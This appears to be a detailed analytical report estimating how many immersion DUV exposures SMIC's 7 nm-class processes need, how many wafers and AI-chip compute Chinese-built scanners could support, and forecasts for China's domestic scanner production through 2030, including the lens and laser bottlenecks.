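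These numbers must leave out the coarser layers, which a fab can print on older and cheaper scanners. AnandTech's *Early TSMC 5nm Test Chip Yields 80%, HVM Coming in H1 2020* assumes about 60 masks in total for a 16 nm chip and puts TSMC's 7 nm process at 90 to 95. The count of 34 was a forecast by a company that sells EUV machines, made years before anyone mass-produced 7 nm chips. Tom's Hardware's *ASML's roadmap for chipmaking lithography tools examined* still gives the same number in 2026.

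An estimate specific to SMIC is a little higher. Patel, Ahmad and Xie (2023), in *China AI & Semiconductors Rise*, count more than 60 lithography layers in SMIC's 7 nm process, about 40 of them critical. Forty immersion exposures is therefore a reasonable figure for N+2, and 60 would be a cautious one because it assumes that SMIC uses immersion scanners even for layers that don't need them.

N+3's immersion exposures are harder to count because TechInsights' *HiSilicon Kirin 9030 Pro Process Flow Analysis*, which reconstructs the complete set of masks, is available in detail only to subscribers. TSMC's 5 nm process allows an indirect estimate. *Details of TSMC's IEDM Presentation on N5* (McLellan, 2020) reports that the process has more than ten EUV layers. Each replaces three to five immersion masks, with different figures in the talk, the paper and the paper's diagram. McLellan estimates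 that the process has about 75 masks and would have needed over 100 without EUV. AnandTech puts the number without EUV at more than 110, at least 15 to 20 more than at 7 nm. Adding 15 to 20 to N+2's 40 immersion exposures gives 55 to 60 for a true 5 nm process.

N+3 falls slightly short of a true 5 nm process. Ahmad and Wagner measured 113 million transistors per square millimetre, slightly more than TSMC's N6, an improved 7 nm process. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) also found it much less dense than commercial 5 nm processes. SMIC probably won't match TSMC's 5 nm density until its next process, N+4, which Ahmad and Wagner expect to need quadruple patterning on at least one more wiring layer. A fair guess for N+3 is fifty exposures, halfway between the counts for N+2 and a true 5 nm process.

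| Process | Finest-layer exposures per wafer | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 28 nm | 6 immersion | van den Brink |
| N+2 | 40 immersion | Patel and colleagues, 2023 |
| N+3 | 50 immersion | Assumed |
| True 5 nm without EUV | 60 immersion | Assumed, from total mask counts |
| 7 nm with EUV | 9 EUV | van den Brink |

EUV scanners are slower per exposure than immersion scanners, but they save a lot of scanner time because they need fewer exposures. ASML specifies at least 170 wafers an hour for its NXE:3400C, or 135 if the photoresist needs 50% more light. At those speeds, nine EUV exposures take between three and four minutes per wafer, while 34 immersion exposures at 275 wafers an hour take more than seven.

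Patel, Ahmad and Xie estimated that doing without EUV would raise the lithography cost of a 5 nm process by 55% to 60%, but the cost of the whole process by only about 20%, before any loss of yield. A government could pay that, but a country that can't buy scanners would find it harder to supply the extra machine time.

### From exposures to wafers

The number of wafers one scanner can support each month is

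W = r × h × u / n

where r is the number of exposures per hour, h the hours in a month (about 730), u the share of those hours that the machine spends on production wafers, and n the number of immersion exposures each wafer needs.

ASML (2015) rated the NXT:1980Di at 275 wafers an hour, but that speed is a poor choice for r because it depends on the dose, the amount of light that the photoresist needs. A higher dose gives cleaner edges but takes longer. Patel and colleagues assumed in 2023 that SMIC runs older machines and uses twice the dose on which ASML bases its specifications, so they estimated 165 exposures an hour.

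They also calculated that 15 such scanners could support a fab starting 30,000 wafers a month. At 60 exposures per wafer, every scanner would have to run nonstop. At 40, the scanners would have to run about two-thirds of the time, which is much more plausible. The estimate of 15 scanners holds up, but only because using a cautiously high number of exposures makes up for leaving out downtime.

The table below assumes that u is 80% for the ASML machine. The remaining 20% covers maintenance, breakdowns, test wafers and time spent waiting for work.

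The speed and uptime of the Chinese machine are assumptions, because no Chinese toolmaker has published either for an immersion scanner working in a fab. The speed estimate starts from ASML's immersion scanners of 2010, which processed 175 wafers an hour (Raaijmakers, 2021). Reducing that in the same proportion as Patel and colleagues' figure for the NXT:1980Di gives about 100 wafers an hour. A new design will break down more often, so the table sets u at 60%.

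| | ASML NXT:1980Di | Slower Chinese scanner |
|---|---|---|
| Exposures per hour | 165 (estimate for SMIC) | 100 (assumed) |
| Share of hours in production | 80% (assumed) | 60% (assumed) |
| Exposures per month | 96,000 | 44,000 |
| Wafers per month at 28 nm | 16,000 | 7,300 |
| Wafers per month on N+2 | 2,400 | 1,100 |
| Wafers per month on N+3 | 1,900 | 880 |
| Wafers per month at true 5 nm | 1,600 | 730 |

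One Chinese scanner with these specifications could support roughly 1,000 wafers a month at SMIC's advanced processes, a bit less than half as many as an ASML machine. The same scanner could support more than 7,000 at 28 nm, so a monthly wafer figure for a Chinese scanner means little unless the process is specified.

These estimates are very uncertain. If the Chinese machine made only 50 exposures an hour and ran 40% of the time, it would support about 290 N+3 wafers a month. The ASML machine could support 3,600 if SMIC ran it at full catalogue speed 90% of the time. The ASML column is at least consistent with SMIC's apparent production. SMIC's estimated 60,000 advanced wafers a month would occupy 25 to 31 scanners, a small part of the roughly 250 that China bought between 2021 and 2025.

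### Overlay and added steps

A scanner that prints fast enough may still place its patterns too inaccurately. On N+3 the lowest wires are 21.5 to 24 nm wide at a pitch of 32.5 nm, so the gaps between them are about 10 nm. A cut that severs one wire without touching its neighbours has about 5 nm to spare on each side. That margin has to cover misalignment, errors in the size of the cut and variation in the wires.

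Overlay specifications can understate the error a fab will see in production. ASML's 1.2 nm figure for the NXT:1980Di applies when the same machine prints both layers with the wafer on the same holder. For the later NXT:1980Fi, the figure is 2.5 nm when different machines print the two layers. Van den Brink expected the NXT:1980Di to achieve under 3.5 nm on product wafers, which warp as the fab heats them and covers them with films. A fab can stay closer to the best figure by sending each wafer back to the scanner that printed its earlier layers, but then the wafer has to wait for that machine even when others are idle.

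Fabs can use extra exposures to compensate for poor overlay. In Chen's process, neighbouring lines are made of two different materials, and each of the two cut exposures is paired with an etch that removes only one of them, so a cut can spill onto the neighbouring line without damaging it. A Chinese scanner with worse overlay than ASML's might therefore need more than 50 exposures for an N+3 wafer, or produce fewer working dies from the same 50. Raaijmakers gives the overlay of ASML's 2010 machines as 3 nm, about twice that of the NXT:2000i, so a Chinese scanner that matched the 2010 machines in speed and precision would probably struggle on the finest layers.

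Every exposure also brings more coating, etching, deposition and cleaning, and each of these can leave a particle or damage a line. AnandTech's *‘Better Yield on 5nm than 7nm’* suggests that TSMC's 5 nm process had fewer defects than its 7 nm process at the same stage of development partly because EUV had removed some of these steps. TSMC was down to 0.10 or 0.11 defects per square centimetre in 2020.

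By a rough estimate, the extra immersion exposures in SMIC's N+3 process could cut the yield of a 400 mm² die from 35% on N+2 to 27%. This assumes that N+2 has 0.26 fatal defects per square centimetre, as Epoch AI's phone-chip example implies, and that defects rise in proportion to immersion exposures, to 0.33 on N+3. The real relationship is surely less regular, since a mature step can add almost no defects and a new one can ruin half the wafer.

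Engineers catch some errors by measuring overlay, which is how well each layer lines up with the ones beneath it. Van den Brink expected 59 to 65 overlay measurements per wafer for 7 nm with immersion, compared with 7 at 28 nm and 12 for 7 nm with EUV. If the resist pattern is out of place, the fab can strip it off and print it again before etching, which saves the wafer but uses another exposure.

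### What is known about SMIC's yields

SMIC doesn't publish yields for its advanced processes, and outside estimates vary widely. In 2023, Patel and colleagues rejected rumours of a 10% yield on N+2. They had heard from Chinese sources that the defect density was about 0.14 per square centimetre, roughly twice TSMC's on comparable processes. Microscope images showed clean, regular transistors, and phones with the N+2 chip varied little in performance. In 2025, Patel and colleagues called SMIC's 7 nm-class yields poor, particularly on large dies like the Ascend's.

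Die size could explain most of that apparent change of mind. At 0.14 defects per square centimetre, 83% of 137 mm² phone chips would work but only 39% of the 665 mm² dies in a 910C. Morgan Stanley expected an even lower yield for the Ascend, 30% by the end of 2025, according to Wccftech's *Morgan Stanley Guts SMIC’s Huawei AI GPU Revenue By More Than 50%* (2025), which relied on a snippet of the bank's report on social media. If that figure refers to the 665 mm² die, it implies 0.18 defects per square centimetre. Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026* also describes low yields at SMIC as a threat to Cambricon, another Chinese designer of large AI chips.

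This evidence mainly concerns SMIC's N+2 process, but the Ascend 950 uses N+3. In late 2025, the research firm TrendForce still described N+2 as SMIC's most stable and best-yielding advanced process.

Teardowns of the Kirin 9030 show that N+3 can make a commercial phone chip of about 140 mm², but they can't measure its yield, because every chip sold has already passed its tests. They can only reveal signs of manufacturing difficulty. Ahmad and Wagner found that the trenches for the lowest wires narrow towards the bottom much more than those in the layers above, which they attribute to the tight pitch. The transistor fins are taller and thinner than those of TSMC's N6, which makes them harder to manufacture. Two of the chip's three types of processor core also failed to hold their rated top speed, but the cause could be heat, power or stability, and not necessarily the manufacturing.

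TechInsights is more pessimistic. Its analyst Rajesh Krishnamurthy expected N+3 to face "significant yield challenges" because SMIC had used DUV to shrink the pitch of its wires so far. TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026) concludes that N+3 won't be viable for data-centre AI chips, which have much larger dies than phone chips.

Huawei has gone ahead anyway, and Epoch AI reports that the 950PR was in mass production in the first quarter of 2026. TechInsights may be right that N+3 makes no commercial sense for AI chips, but Huawei has few alternatives and Chinese customers will pay for what it can make. The 950's dies are also only half the size of the largest a scanner can print. TechInsights' own *The $100 Billion Question* recommends this approach, arguing that smaller dies and advanced packaging could bring Chinese AI chips to reasonable yields.

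### Eight months from wafer to accelerator

JP Morgan estimates that SMIC needs about eight months to turn a blank wafer into a packaged Ascend chip, while TSMC needs around three months for similar processes (Tom's Hardware, *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue*, 2026). Fabrication takes six of SMIC's eight months, and packaging and module assembly take the other two (3DTested, 2025). The estimate was for the 910C, and the 950 could take longer to make because N+3 adds steps.

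Exposure takes up very little of the six months a wafer spends in the fab. At 165 exposures an hour, a wafer's 40 exposures take about 15 minutes in total. The wafer spends the rest of the time in other machines or waiting. Queues grow steeply as a machine approaches full use, and breakdowns make them longer. A fab that has too few scanners and tries to keep them all busy will therefore take a long time to finish each wafer. An all-domestic fab would be in that position, with less reliable machines than SMIC has now.

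Long cycles don't reduce a fab's steady output, but they delay any expansion. If a new fab starts 1,000 wafers every month from January, its first accelerators appear in September, and by the end of December it has finished only the wafers it started from January to April, a third of the year's starts. Yields also improve more slowly, because engineers who change an early step may wait months to test the effect on a finished die.

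### From a wafer to compute

A standard approximation gives the number of whole dies that fit on a round wafer:

N = πd² / 4A − πd / √(2A)

where d is the wafer's diameter and A the area of a die. The first term divides the wafer's area by the die's, and the second subtracts the incomplete dies around the edge. For a 400 mm² die on a 300 mm wafer, that is 177 − 33, or about 143.

At the 35% yield used in the earlier examples, one wafer is enough for 25 Ascend 950s, or about 13 H100e. Every 1,000 wafers started each month therefore add around 150,000 H100e a year, before packaging losses.

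Defect density and die size can both change this greatly. The next table gives H100e per wafer, assuming that all working compute dies have the same performance per square millimetre as the 950's.

| Fatal defects per cm² | Basis | 200 mm² dies | 400 mm² dies | 665 mm² dies | 800 mm² dies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | TSMC's 5 nm process in 2020 | 32 | 25 | 18 | 15 |
| 0.14 | N+2 in 2023, from Patel and colleagues | 30 | 21 | 13 | 11 |
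| 0.18 | Implied by Morgan Stanley's 30% | 27 | 18 | 10 | 8 |
| 0.26 | Implied by Epoch AI's 70% for a phone chip | 23 | 13 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.33 | N+3, if defects rise with exposures | 20 | 10 | 4 | 2 |

Smaller dies give Huawei more compute per wafer and lose less of it when defect rates are high. At 0.26 defects per square centimetre, shrinking the die from 665 to 400 mm² doubles the compute from each wafer. Raising the defect rate from 0.14 to 0.33 per square centimetre cuts a wafer's compute by a factor of two with 400 mm² dies and by a factor of more than four with 800 mm² dies.

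Shrinking each compute die to 200 mm² would in theory raise it by another three-quarters. But each accelerator would then need four compute dies instead of two, the connections between them would take up more of their area, and a packaging fault could waste all four. For now, 400 mm² is probably a sensible compromise.

Thirteen H100e per wafer is a reasonable middle estimate. It may be too high for N+3, since Epoch AI's 70% is for a phone chip made on the more mature N+2. But the two other estimates for N+2 imply fewer defects, and Huawei can sell dies with some faulty cores.

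Combined with the scanner figures, this implies that an NXT:1980Di working only on N+3 wafers for the Ascend 950 could support about 300,000 H100e a year before packaging losses. The assumed Chinese scanner could support about 135,000. If it could handle only 290 wafers a month and N+3 had 0.33 defects per square centimetre, the total would fall to about 35,000.

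## Can China build immersion scanners, and how many a year?

China appears to have started manufacturing immersion scanners in 2026. On 27 July, The Information's *China Begins Mass Production of Homegrown DUV Chip Tools* cited two people familiar with the situation as saying that a state-backed company in Shanghai was making them. The company planned to build about five in 2026 and about 20 in 2027. Its first customers would be SMIC, CXMT and Hua Hong Semiconductor, a contract chipmaker in the same group as Huali.

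Reuters then named the company as Shanghai Aishengna Electronic Technology Group, citing one anonymous source. The source also said that the scanner needs more testing and is far from matching ASML's, according to The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026). Reuters took the figures of five and 20 from The Information. Nearly everything published about these machines therefore comes from at most three people, and Reuters' source could be one of The Information's two. Neither Aishengna nor its customers answered Reuters' questions.

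Most of the scanner's parts are Chinese, but some critical ones still come from Japan, according to Tom's Hardware's *China begins mass production of homegrown immersion chipmaking machines in major breakthrough* (2026), which summarises The Information's article. Delays at Chinese suppliers had also held back production in 2026. Chips made on these scanners could count as all-domestic, but not if the scanners' components must also be Chinese.

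### What "mass production" means here

Aishengna has apparently moved from one-off prototypes to building several copies of one design. For five machines, "limited production", the phrase used in *China's DUV shock* (Li, 2026), is more accurate than "mass production". Tom's Hardware reports that the first machines are for validating production lines. To do this, a fab runs test wafers through the new scanner, compares the results with those from its existing machines and works through the faults with the toolmaker. This could take many months.

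Reports disagree about how many machines have reached customers. DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) reported on 30 July that Aishengna had delivered its first five. A day earlier, Reuters had described the deliveries as still to come. In November, CFi.CN's *国产DUV光刻机量产突破 28nm设备加速替代* (2026), an article on a Chinese financial site, still described production as small-scale, with about five deliveries expected in 2026. DIGITIMES may have mistaken the year's plan for completed deliveries, or counted trial machines that fabs already had. Some of the five are probably in fabs by now, but they are unlikely to be making AI chips for sale.

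CSIS warns that Chinese companies and local governments have strong reasons to exaggerate breakthroughs, because good news wins them money and recognition from Beijing. That warning applies less to Aishengna, which has no website and has announced nothing, but this means nobody outside the programme knows the scanner's speed, overlay or uptime.

### SMEE, Yuliangsheng and the merger

Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE) has been trying to build advanced scanners since 2002, when the Chinese government assigned it to make a dry 193 nm machine. It fell well short, and the government started a new project in 2008. *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*, a June 2026 study by the forecasting group AI Futures Project and the publication The Substrate, says SMEE earned about $50 million from a 248 nm scanner in the early 2010s, then dropped it for lack of interest.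 It also says SMEE built a prototype of a dry 193 nm scanner, the SSA600, in 2011. Tom's Hardware reports that the SSA600 was in mass production by May 2025, but the AI Futures Project found negligible sales.

SMEE has mostly sold i-line tools, which use 365 nm light and are suitable only for older chips and packaging. CSIS puts SMEE's share of even the world i-line market at 4%. A government contract from December 2025 gives some idea of what SMEE can reliably build. It was for a 248 nm scanner with 110 nm resolution and 15 nm overlay, priced at about $16 million.

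SMEE has also been working on an immersion scanner, the SSA800, for 28 nm chips. One of its shareholders claimed online in December 2023 that SMEE had succeeded, but promptly deleted the post. By then, Chinese chipmakers had little faith in SMEE's machines. A Chinese chip executive told the Financial Times that year that "no chip manufacturer has ever dared to activate such a machine".

Yuliangsheng seems to have moved faster. It was founded in 2022 and belongs to SiCarrier, a toolmaker that grew out of Huawei. In September 2025 the Financial Times reported that SMIC was testing Yuliangsheng's immersion scanner for 28 nm chips, and that mass production could begin as early as 2027. It compared the machine to ASML's NXT:1950i, released around 2008. Tom's Hardware reports, without official confirmation, that Yuliangsheng had delivered three machines to fabs for testing by late 2025.

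Aishengna has combined the two efforts by taking in teams from both SMEE and Yuliangsheng. Two state-owned shareholders set it up in August 2023 with 7 billion yuan (about $1 billion). It shares a Shanghai address with Yuliangsheng, so its scanner was probably developed from the one at SMIC. In March 2026, SMIC's co-founder and the heads of three other chip companies called the country's tool industry "small, fragmented, and weak" and asked for this kind of consolidation.

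SMEE, which still builds machines under its own name, claimed in November 2026 that Chinese suppliers provide more than 90% of the key components in its front-end systems, which make chips rather than package them, according to DIGITIMES's *China's lithography ambitions gain ground as SMEE claims 90% local sourcing* (2026). This is weak evidence about Aishengna's scanner, because the front-end machines that SMEE is known to have sold are dry and have much easier requirements. The percentage also counts every key component equally, and the foreign ones could well include the hardest to replace.

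### Five machines against ASML's 130

ASML expects to ship about 130 immersion scanners in 2026. It plans to raise its capacity by 30% in 2027, to roughly 170 a year, and may add another 30% in 2028, to roughly 220. Aishengna's five machines in 2026 would equal 4% of ASML's output, and 20 in 2027 would equal 12%. Making 20 a year would still probably make China the second-largest producer. Nikon, the only other company that sells immersion scanners, sold 11 in its 2024 financial year and none in the first three quarters of the next, according to Tom's Hardware's *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV* (2026).

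Replacing China's imported machines would take far longer. *Lithography War* (@lithos_graphein, 2026), an essay by a pseudonymous writer on lithography, estimates that China has 350 advanced ASML tools in operation. At 20 a year, Aishengna would need more than 17 years to build that many.

However, AI chips need only a small part of that fleet. SMIC's estimated advanced capacity would occupy 25 to 31 ASML scanners, or 55 to 68 of the slower Chinese scanners assumed earlier. Twenty of these Chinese scanners could support about 18,000 N+3 wafers a month if they did nothing else. The Chinese programme could therefore matter more than comparisons with ASML's output suggest. The bigger doubt is whether Aishengna's scanners can print N+3 wafers at all.

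### From 28 nm to 7 nm

A scanner that can make 28 nm chips already has almost all the resolution it needs for 7 nm chips, because multipatterning starts from a pitch of about 76 nm or more. The terms "28 nm" and "7 nm" name generations of chips, not the width of the lines a scanner prints. So reports can truthfully describe a 28 nm scanner as capable of 7 nm, or even 5 nm in theory.

Overlay is much harder. Misalignment uses up part of the 5 nm margin beside each cut in N+3's lowest wires. If it is random and independent of the other errors, their squares add, so the room left for everything else is

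r = √(5² − o²)

where o is the overlay error in nanometres. An overlay of 2.5 nm, as on ASML's NXT:1980Fi, leaves 4.3 nm. An overlay of 4 nm leaves 3 nm, and one of 5 nm leaves nothing. The finest wires on a 28 nm chip are about 90 nm apart, nearly three times as far as on N+3. If the margin grows in proportion, it is about 14 nm, and a scanner with an overlay of 5 nm would do perfectly well. The same scanner would be useless for N+3's lowest wires.

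A scanner reliable enough for 28 nm production could also be too unreliable for 7 nm, because a 7 nm-class wafer needs many more exposures. If 1% of exposures went wrong badly enough to ruin the wafer or force the fab to reprint the layer, this would affect 6% of wafers in a 28 nm process with 6 immersion exposures. It would affect 33% of wafers with 40 exposures, as on N+2, and 39% with 50.

Breakdowns will disrupt production more while Chinese scanners are scarce. Five machines shared among three companies leave each fab with one or two, so a single fault could stop much of a production line. Sending wafers to another scanner would keep them moving but worsen overlay. JP Morgan's analysts made a similar point in a note on the July news, writing that what matters in volume manufacturing is "yield, overlay, throughput and reliability over thousands of wafer runs".

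Toolmakers fix these problems by studying wafers from working fabs. TrendForce's *China Semicon Equipment* (2026) considers the lack of this close feedback the main barrier to Chinese tools at advanced nodes. Fabs have had little reason to provide it, because time spent on a poor scanner is lost production time. Since the end of 2025, China has required new fabs to buy at least half their equipment from Chinese companies. A fab could meet much of this requirement with etching, deposition and cleaning tools, which Chinese companies already make well, so the rule may not guarantee customers for the new scanners, although Tom's Hardware thinks it does. The threat of losing ASML's service is probably a stronger incentive to use Chinese scanners.

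SMIC could start by using the new machines for the coarser layers of a 7 nm-class chip and keep its ASML scanners for the finest ones. That would be the quickest way for Aishengna to increase China's output of AI chips. But those chips wouldn't be made only with Chinese tools, and a fab that had only Chinese scanners would have to use them for the finest layers too.

### The forecasts

The AI Futures Project and The Substrate made the most explicit forecast, a month before the July news. They used base rates from the history of ASML and its customers to estimate when Chinese immersion scanners capable of 7 nm production would enter large-scale commercial use.

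One of their methods assumes that SMEE will take as long as the whole industry did to reach commercial 7 nm production. Nikon delivered the first DUV scanner for research in 1988, and TSMC began commercial 7 nm production 30 years later, in 2018. Adding 30 years to SMEE's founding in 2002 gives 2032. The method can also start from the first 248 nm scanner, which ASML shipped in 1991, 27 years before TSMC's 7 nm production. SMEE reached that stage in 2011, which gives 2038.

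The other method compares individual machines. The forecasters judged Yuliangsheng's 2025 prototype to be about as good as ASML's scanners of 2007. ASML produced the NXT:1980Di, which can make 7 nm chips, in 2015, and TSMC began making 7 nm chips in volume in 2018. Adding the same gaps of eight and 11 years to 2025 gives 2033 for a comparable Chinese scanner and 2036 for volume production of 7 nm chips.

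The method based on machines is more convincing, because the 30 years between 1988 and 2018 mainly reflect how fast the whole chip industry was shrinking its transistors. ASML could not have sold a 7 nm scanner in 1995 even if it had known how to build one, because nobody had a 7 nm process to use it in. The 2036 date has some of the same problem, since it includes the time TSMC spent developing its process. But SMIC already has a 7 nm-class process and needs only a scanner that can run it.

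The forecasters present these dates as a starting point, to be adjusted for China's circumstances. China knows which approaches worked for ASML, can take apart the ASML machines it owns, and has recruited some of the company's former engineers. It also has far more state funding than ASML had, and AI could speed up the software and simulation work. But Chinese suppliers of critical parts have much less experience than ASML's had. The forecasters don't quantify these factors, and they call the effect of AI a large source of uncertainty.

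Analysts at the Swiss bank UBS are more optimistic. They expect high-volume manufacturing with Chinese immersion scanners in two to five years, or 2028 to 2031, according to TNW's *UBS says China is unlikely to match ASML’s top tool this decade*. They looked at patents for light sources and lasers and judged China to be roughly where ASML was in 2004. Patents show what engineers are working on, but they don't reliably show whether a complete scanner will hold its alignment for months. UBS's meaning of "high volume" is also unclear. TrendForce's *China’s DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026) takes it to mean production of the scanners themselves, while chipmakers normally use the phrase for production of chips. Neither account ties the forecast to 7 nm.

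Dylan Patel, lead author on the SemiAnalysis reports, predicted in March 2026 that China would have fully indigenised DUV tools by 2030. The forecast is demanding because such tools could not use Japanese components, as Aishengna's machine does, but it doesn't specify how many scanners China would have or what they could print.

Academics and executives in China's chip industry, including some from the memory maker YMTC and the toolmaker Naura, proposed targets for the five-year plan that runs to 2030: a secure 28 nm supply chain, stable production at 14 nm, and trial operation of a 7 nm line with only Chinese equipment. They know the industry well and were arguing for an ambitious national effort, yet they proposed only a trial line at 7 nm.

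| Forecast or target | Milestone | Date |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, from the industry's history | Large-scale commercial 7 nm production on Chinese scanners | 2032–2038 |
| AI Futures Project, from ASML's machines | The same | 2033–2036 |
| UBS | High-volume manufacturing with immersion DUV | 2028–2031 |
| Dylan Patel | Fully indigenised DUV tools | By 2030 |
| Chinese academics and executives | Trial operation of an all-Chinese 7 nm line | By 2030 (proposed target) |

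Differences in wording explain much of the spread. In May 2026, the American research institute RAND published *How to Forecast China's Lithography Leap*, a study of how to make such forecasts more reliable. It compared crowd forecasting, which pools estimates from many people, with the Delphi method, in which a panel of experts revises its estimates after seeing the group's reasoning. Both groups considered whether China could make advanced lithography equipment by 2026 and by 2030. According to ThinkTankWeekly's summary (2026), the experts were slightly more accurate and stressed how little time China had. But only the 2026 forecasts can be scored so far, so the result is little help in choosing between the dates above.

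### Does the July news refute the June forecast?

The July news does not contradict the forecast of commercial-scale immersion DUV in the mid-2030s, although some coverage treated it as an embarrassment for the forecasters. ChinaTechNews' *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026) pointed out that the forecast was barely a month old when the first machines were reportedly due to ship. But the forecast concerned large-scale 7 nm production, and the news concerned five scanners for validation. The forecasters had also taken Yuliangsheng's plans into account. They expected a machine similar to the NXT:1950i in 2027, able to make 28 nm chips but not 7 nm chips in volume.

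The news should still move the forecast a little. If Aishengna's 2026 scanner is equivalent to the NXT:1950i, China has reached that stage a year earlier than the forecasters assumed. They date the NXT:1950i to 2009, six years before the NXT:1980Di and nine before TSMC's 7 nm production. Adding those gaps to 2026 gives 2032 for a Chinese equivalent of the NXT:1980Di and 2035 for 7 nm production, each one year earlier than in the original forecast. If the NXT:1950i came out in 2008, as Tom's Hardware reports, the forecast dates don't change.

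The choice of milestone changes the estimate more. "Large-scale commercial use" means that a fab can make money with the scanners, or at least compete with fabs that have better ones. A government that wanted AI chips at any price could start much earlier, with slow machines and poor yields. It would need dozens of scanners rather than hundreds, and it could run them on a process that SMIC has already developed. The mid-2030s is a reasonable estimate for a competitive Chinese 7 nm industry, but China could plausibly make some 7 nm-class AI chips with all-Chinese scanners between 2029 and 2031. That range is a judgement based on the UBS forecast and the Chinese proposal for a trial line, and it would be too early if Aishengna's overlay is much worse than that of ASML's 2008 machines.

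The best evidence would be production wafers from SMIC, with a known yield and speed. Without that, the number of scanners that fabs choose to install in 2027 would be better evidence than another announcement from a toolmaker.

### The EUV prototype

Chinese EUV is much further away. In December 2025 Reuters reported that a state project coordinated by Huawei had completed a prototype in Shenzhen early that year, with the help of former ASML engineers and parts from old ASML machines. The prototype filled almost an entire factory floor and generated EUV light, but had not made a working chip. The government wants chips from it by 2028, but Reuters' sources thought 2030 was more realistic. Later reports describe progress on light sources but no exposed wafer. Tom's Hardware wrote in August 2026 that a group in Harbin had reached about 100 watts of EUV light, compared with around 600 in ASML's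 production machines. In The Star's *China's EUV goals not likely this decade* (2026), Ahn Jin-ho, a materials scientist at Hanyang University in South Korea, said that China could demonstrate a single machine but was unlikely to have one fit for volume manufacturing within ten years. UBS agrees, and the AI Futures Project's base rates imply commercial 5 nm production between 2037 and 2044. Any AI chips that China makes with only Chinese-built tools before the mid-2030s will therefore almost certainly depend on immersion DUV.

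### How many scanners by 2030?

No source gives a production plan beyond 2027, so estimates for later years rest on assumptions. The table below gives three possible production paths for Aishengna and any other Chinese maker of immersion scanners.

| | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 3 | 8 | 12 | 16 | 20 | 59 |
| Middle | 5 | 12 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 107 |
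| Fast | 5 | 20 | 40 | 60 | 80 | 205 |

In the fast case, Aishengna meets its target of building 20 machines in 2027 and then raises its annual output by 20 each year. By 2030 China would be building almost 90 immersion scanners a year, the number it bought from ASML in 2024. In the middle case, production reaches 20 a year in 2028, one year late, and in the slow case it doesn't reach that level until 2030. The middle case seems the most likely, because the programme already had trouble with late parts when it was trying to build five machines.

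SMIC would not get all of these scanners, because CXMT needs them for memory and Hua Hong for its own chips. If SMIC got a third, it would have about 20 by the end of 2030 in the slow case, 36 in the middle case and 68 in the fast case. Some of the earliest scanners would probably stay on 28 nm lines permanently, unless Aishengna could improve their overlay after delivery, as Chinese fabs have done with their older ASML machines.

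## What limits Chinese scanner production?

A DUV scanner has tens of thousands of parts in about a dozen major groups. China lags furthest in the projection lens and the laser, according to TNW's *China’s answer to ASML runs on Zeiss lenses, Financial Times reports*, which summarises a September 2026 Financial Times investigation. Two people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that Yuliangsheng's scanner uses projection lenses from the German company Zeiss. Zeiss responded that it sells lithography optics only to ASML, and industry insiders said such lenses could come from China's second-hand market.

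The investigation also gave a higher production figure than the July reports. TrendForce's *Huawei Reportedly Backs China’s DUV Drive, with 12 Systems Targeted by End-2026* (2026) says Yuliangsheng expected to make 12 DUV machines by the end of the year, compared with about five for Aishengna. The 12 may include prototypes or dry machines, or the plan may have grown. Either way, machines built around second-hand lenses are weak evidence that China could build 20 or 100 a year.

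### The projection lens

The projection lens shrinks the mask's pattern by a factor of four and focuses it on the wafer. It typically has 15 to 20 lens elements, each 200 to 300 mm across, and immersion versions add mirrors. It needs a numerical aperture of 1.35 to print lines at a pitch of 76 nm. In 2017, the Chinese government started a project for a scanner with that aperture. The lens in China's earlier 90 nm prototype had an aperture of 0.75.

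Together, all the surfaces must distort the light wave by no more than about a nanometre on average, or one two-hundredth of a wavelength. Larger errors blur the lines and shift them sideways. The sideways shift depends on the pattern and the angle of the light, so two layers can be misaligned even if the wafer was in exactly the right place both times.

Most of the lens elements are very pure fused silica. Lens makers use calcium fluoride where the light is most intense, because years of 193 nm pulses make silica denser and change how it bends light. A large calcium fluoride crystal must grow and cool over weeks or months, since any stress left inside it will spoil the image. Opticians polish each surface, measure it, remove high spots with an ion beam and measure it again, often many times. After coating and assembling the elements, they measure the whole lens and adjust individual surfaces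 to cancel its remaining errors.

That last stage makes a lens very hard to copy. An engineer who takes apart a Zeiss lens can measure the shape and spacing of every element, but some of those shapes correct flaws in that particular lens. A copy will have different flaws, and its makers need the instruments and experience to find and correct them.

Zeiss told Nikkei Asia that the optical system for ASML's newest EUV machine has about 65,000 parts and takes a year to produce (*Can China build its own ASML?*). A DUV lens is simpler and probably takes less time. But even with decades of experience, Zeiss can't expand production quickly. *Zeiss races to break ASML's EUV optics bottleneck* (Li, 2026) describes Zeiss's EUV optics as a constraint on ASML's output.

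China's main centres of lithography optics research are two institutes of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, one in Changchun and one in Shanghai. Companies are trying to turn this kind of research into products. The optics maker Gopptix is expanding a plant next to SMIC's in Beijing, according to Nikkei Asia. Huawei's venture arm, Habo, and another Huawei-backed fund have invested in Fujian Zhiqi Photonics, which the crystal maker Castech spun off in 2022.

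The second fund paid about $15 million for 37% of Zhiqi in 2023, according to TNW, which implies a value of about $40 million for the whole company. ASML paid €1 billion for 24.9% of Zeiss's lithography business in 2016, which implies a value of €4 billion. Zeiss already had large sales, so the difference in value exaggerates the gap in skill. Still, a company as small as Zhiqi was in 2023 would need years of investment before it could make dozens of immersion lenses a year. Chinese optics companies also relied on foreign supply chains, according to The China Project's *China's semiconductor industry can't quit German optics* (2023).

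The Zeiss lenses also make SMIC's tests harder to interpret. If Yuliangsheng's scanner has good overlay, the Zeiss lens may be much of the reason, and the next machine could be worse if it has a Chinese lens.

### The laser

An immersion scanner gets its light from an excimer laser, which sends high-voltage pulses through a mixture of argon, fluorine and neon. Cymer, an American company that ASML bought in 2013, and Japan's Gigaphoton dominate the market. Their immersion lasers fire about 6,000 pulses a second and deliver 60 to 120 watts.

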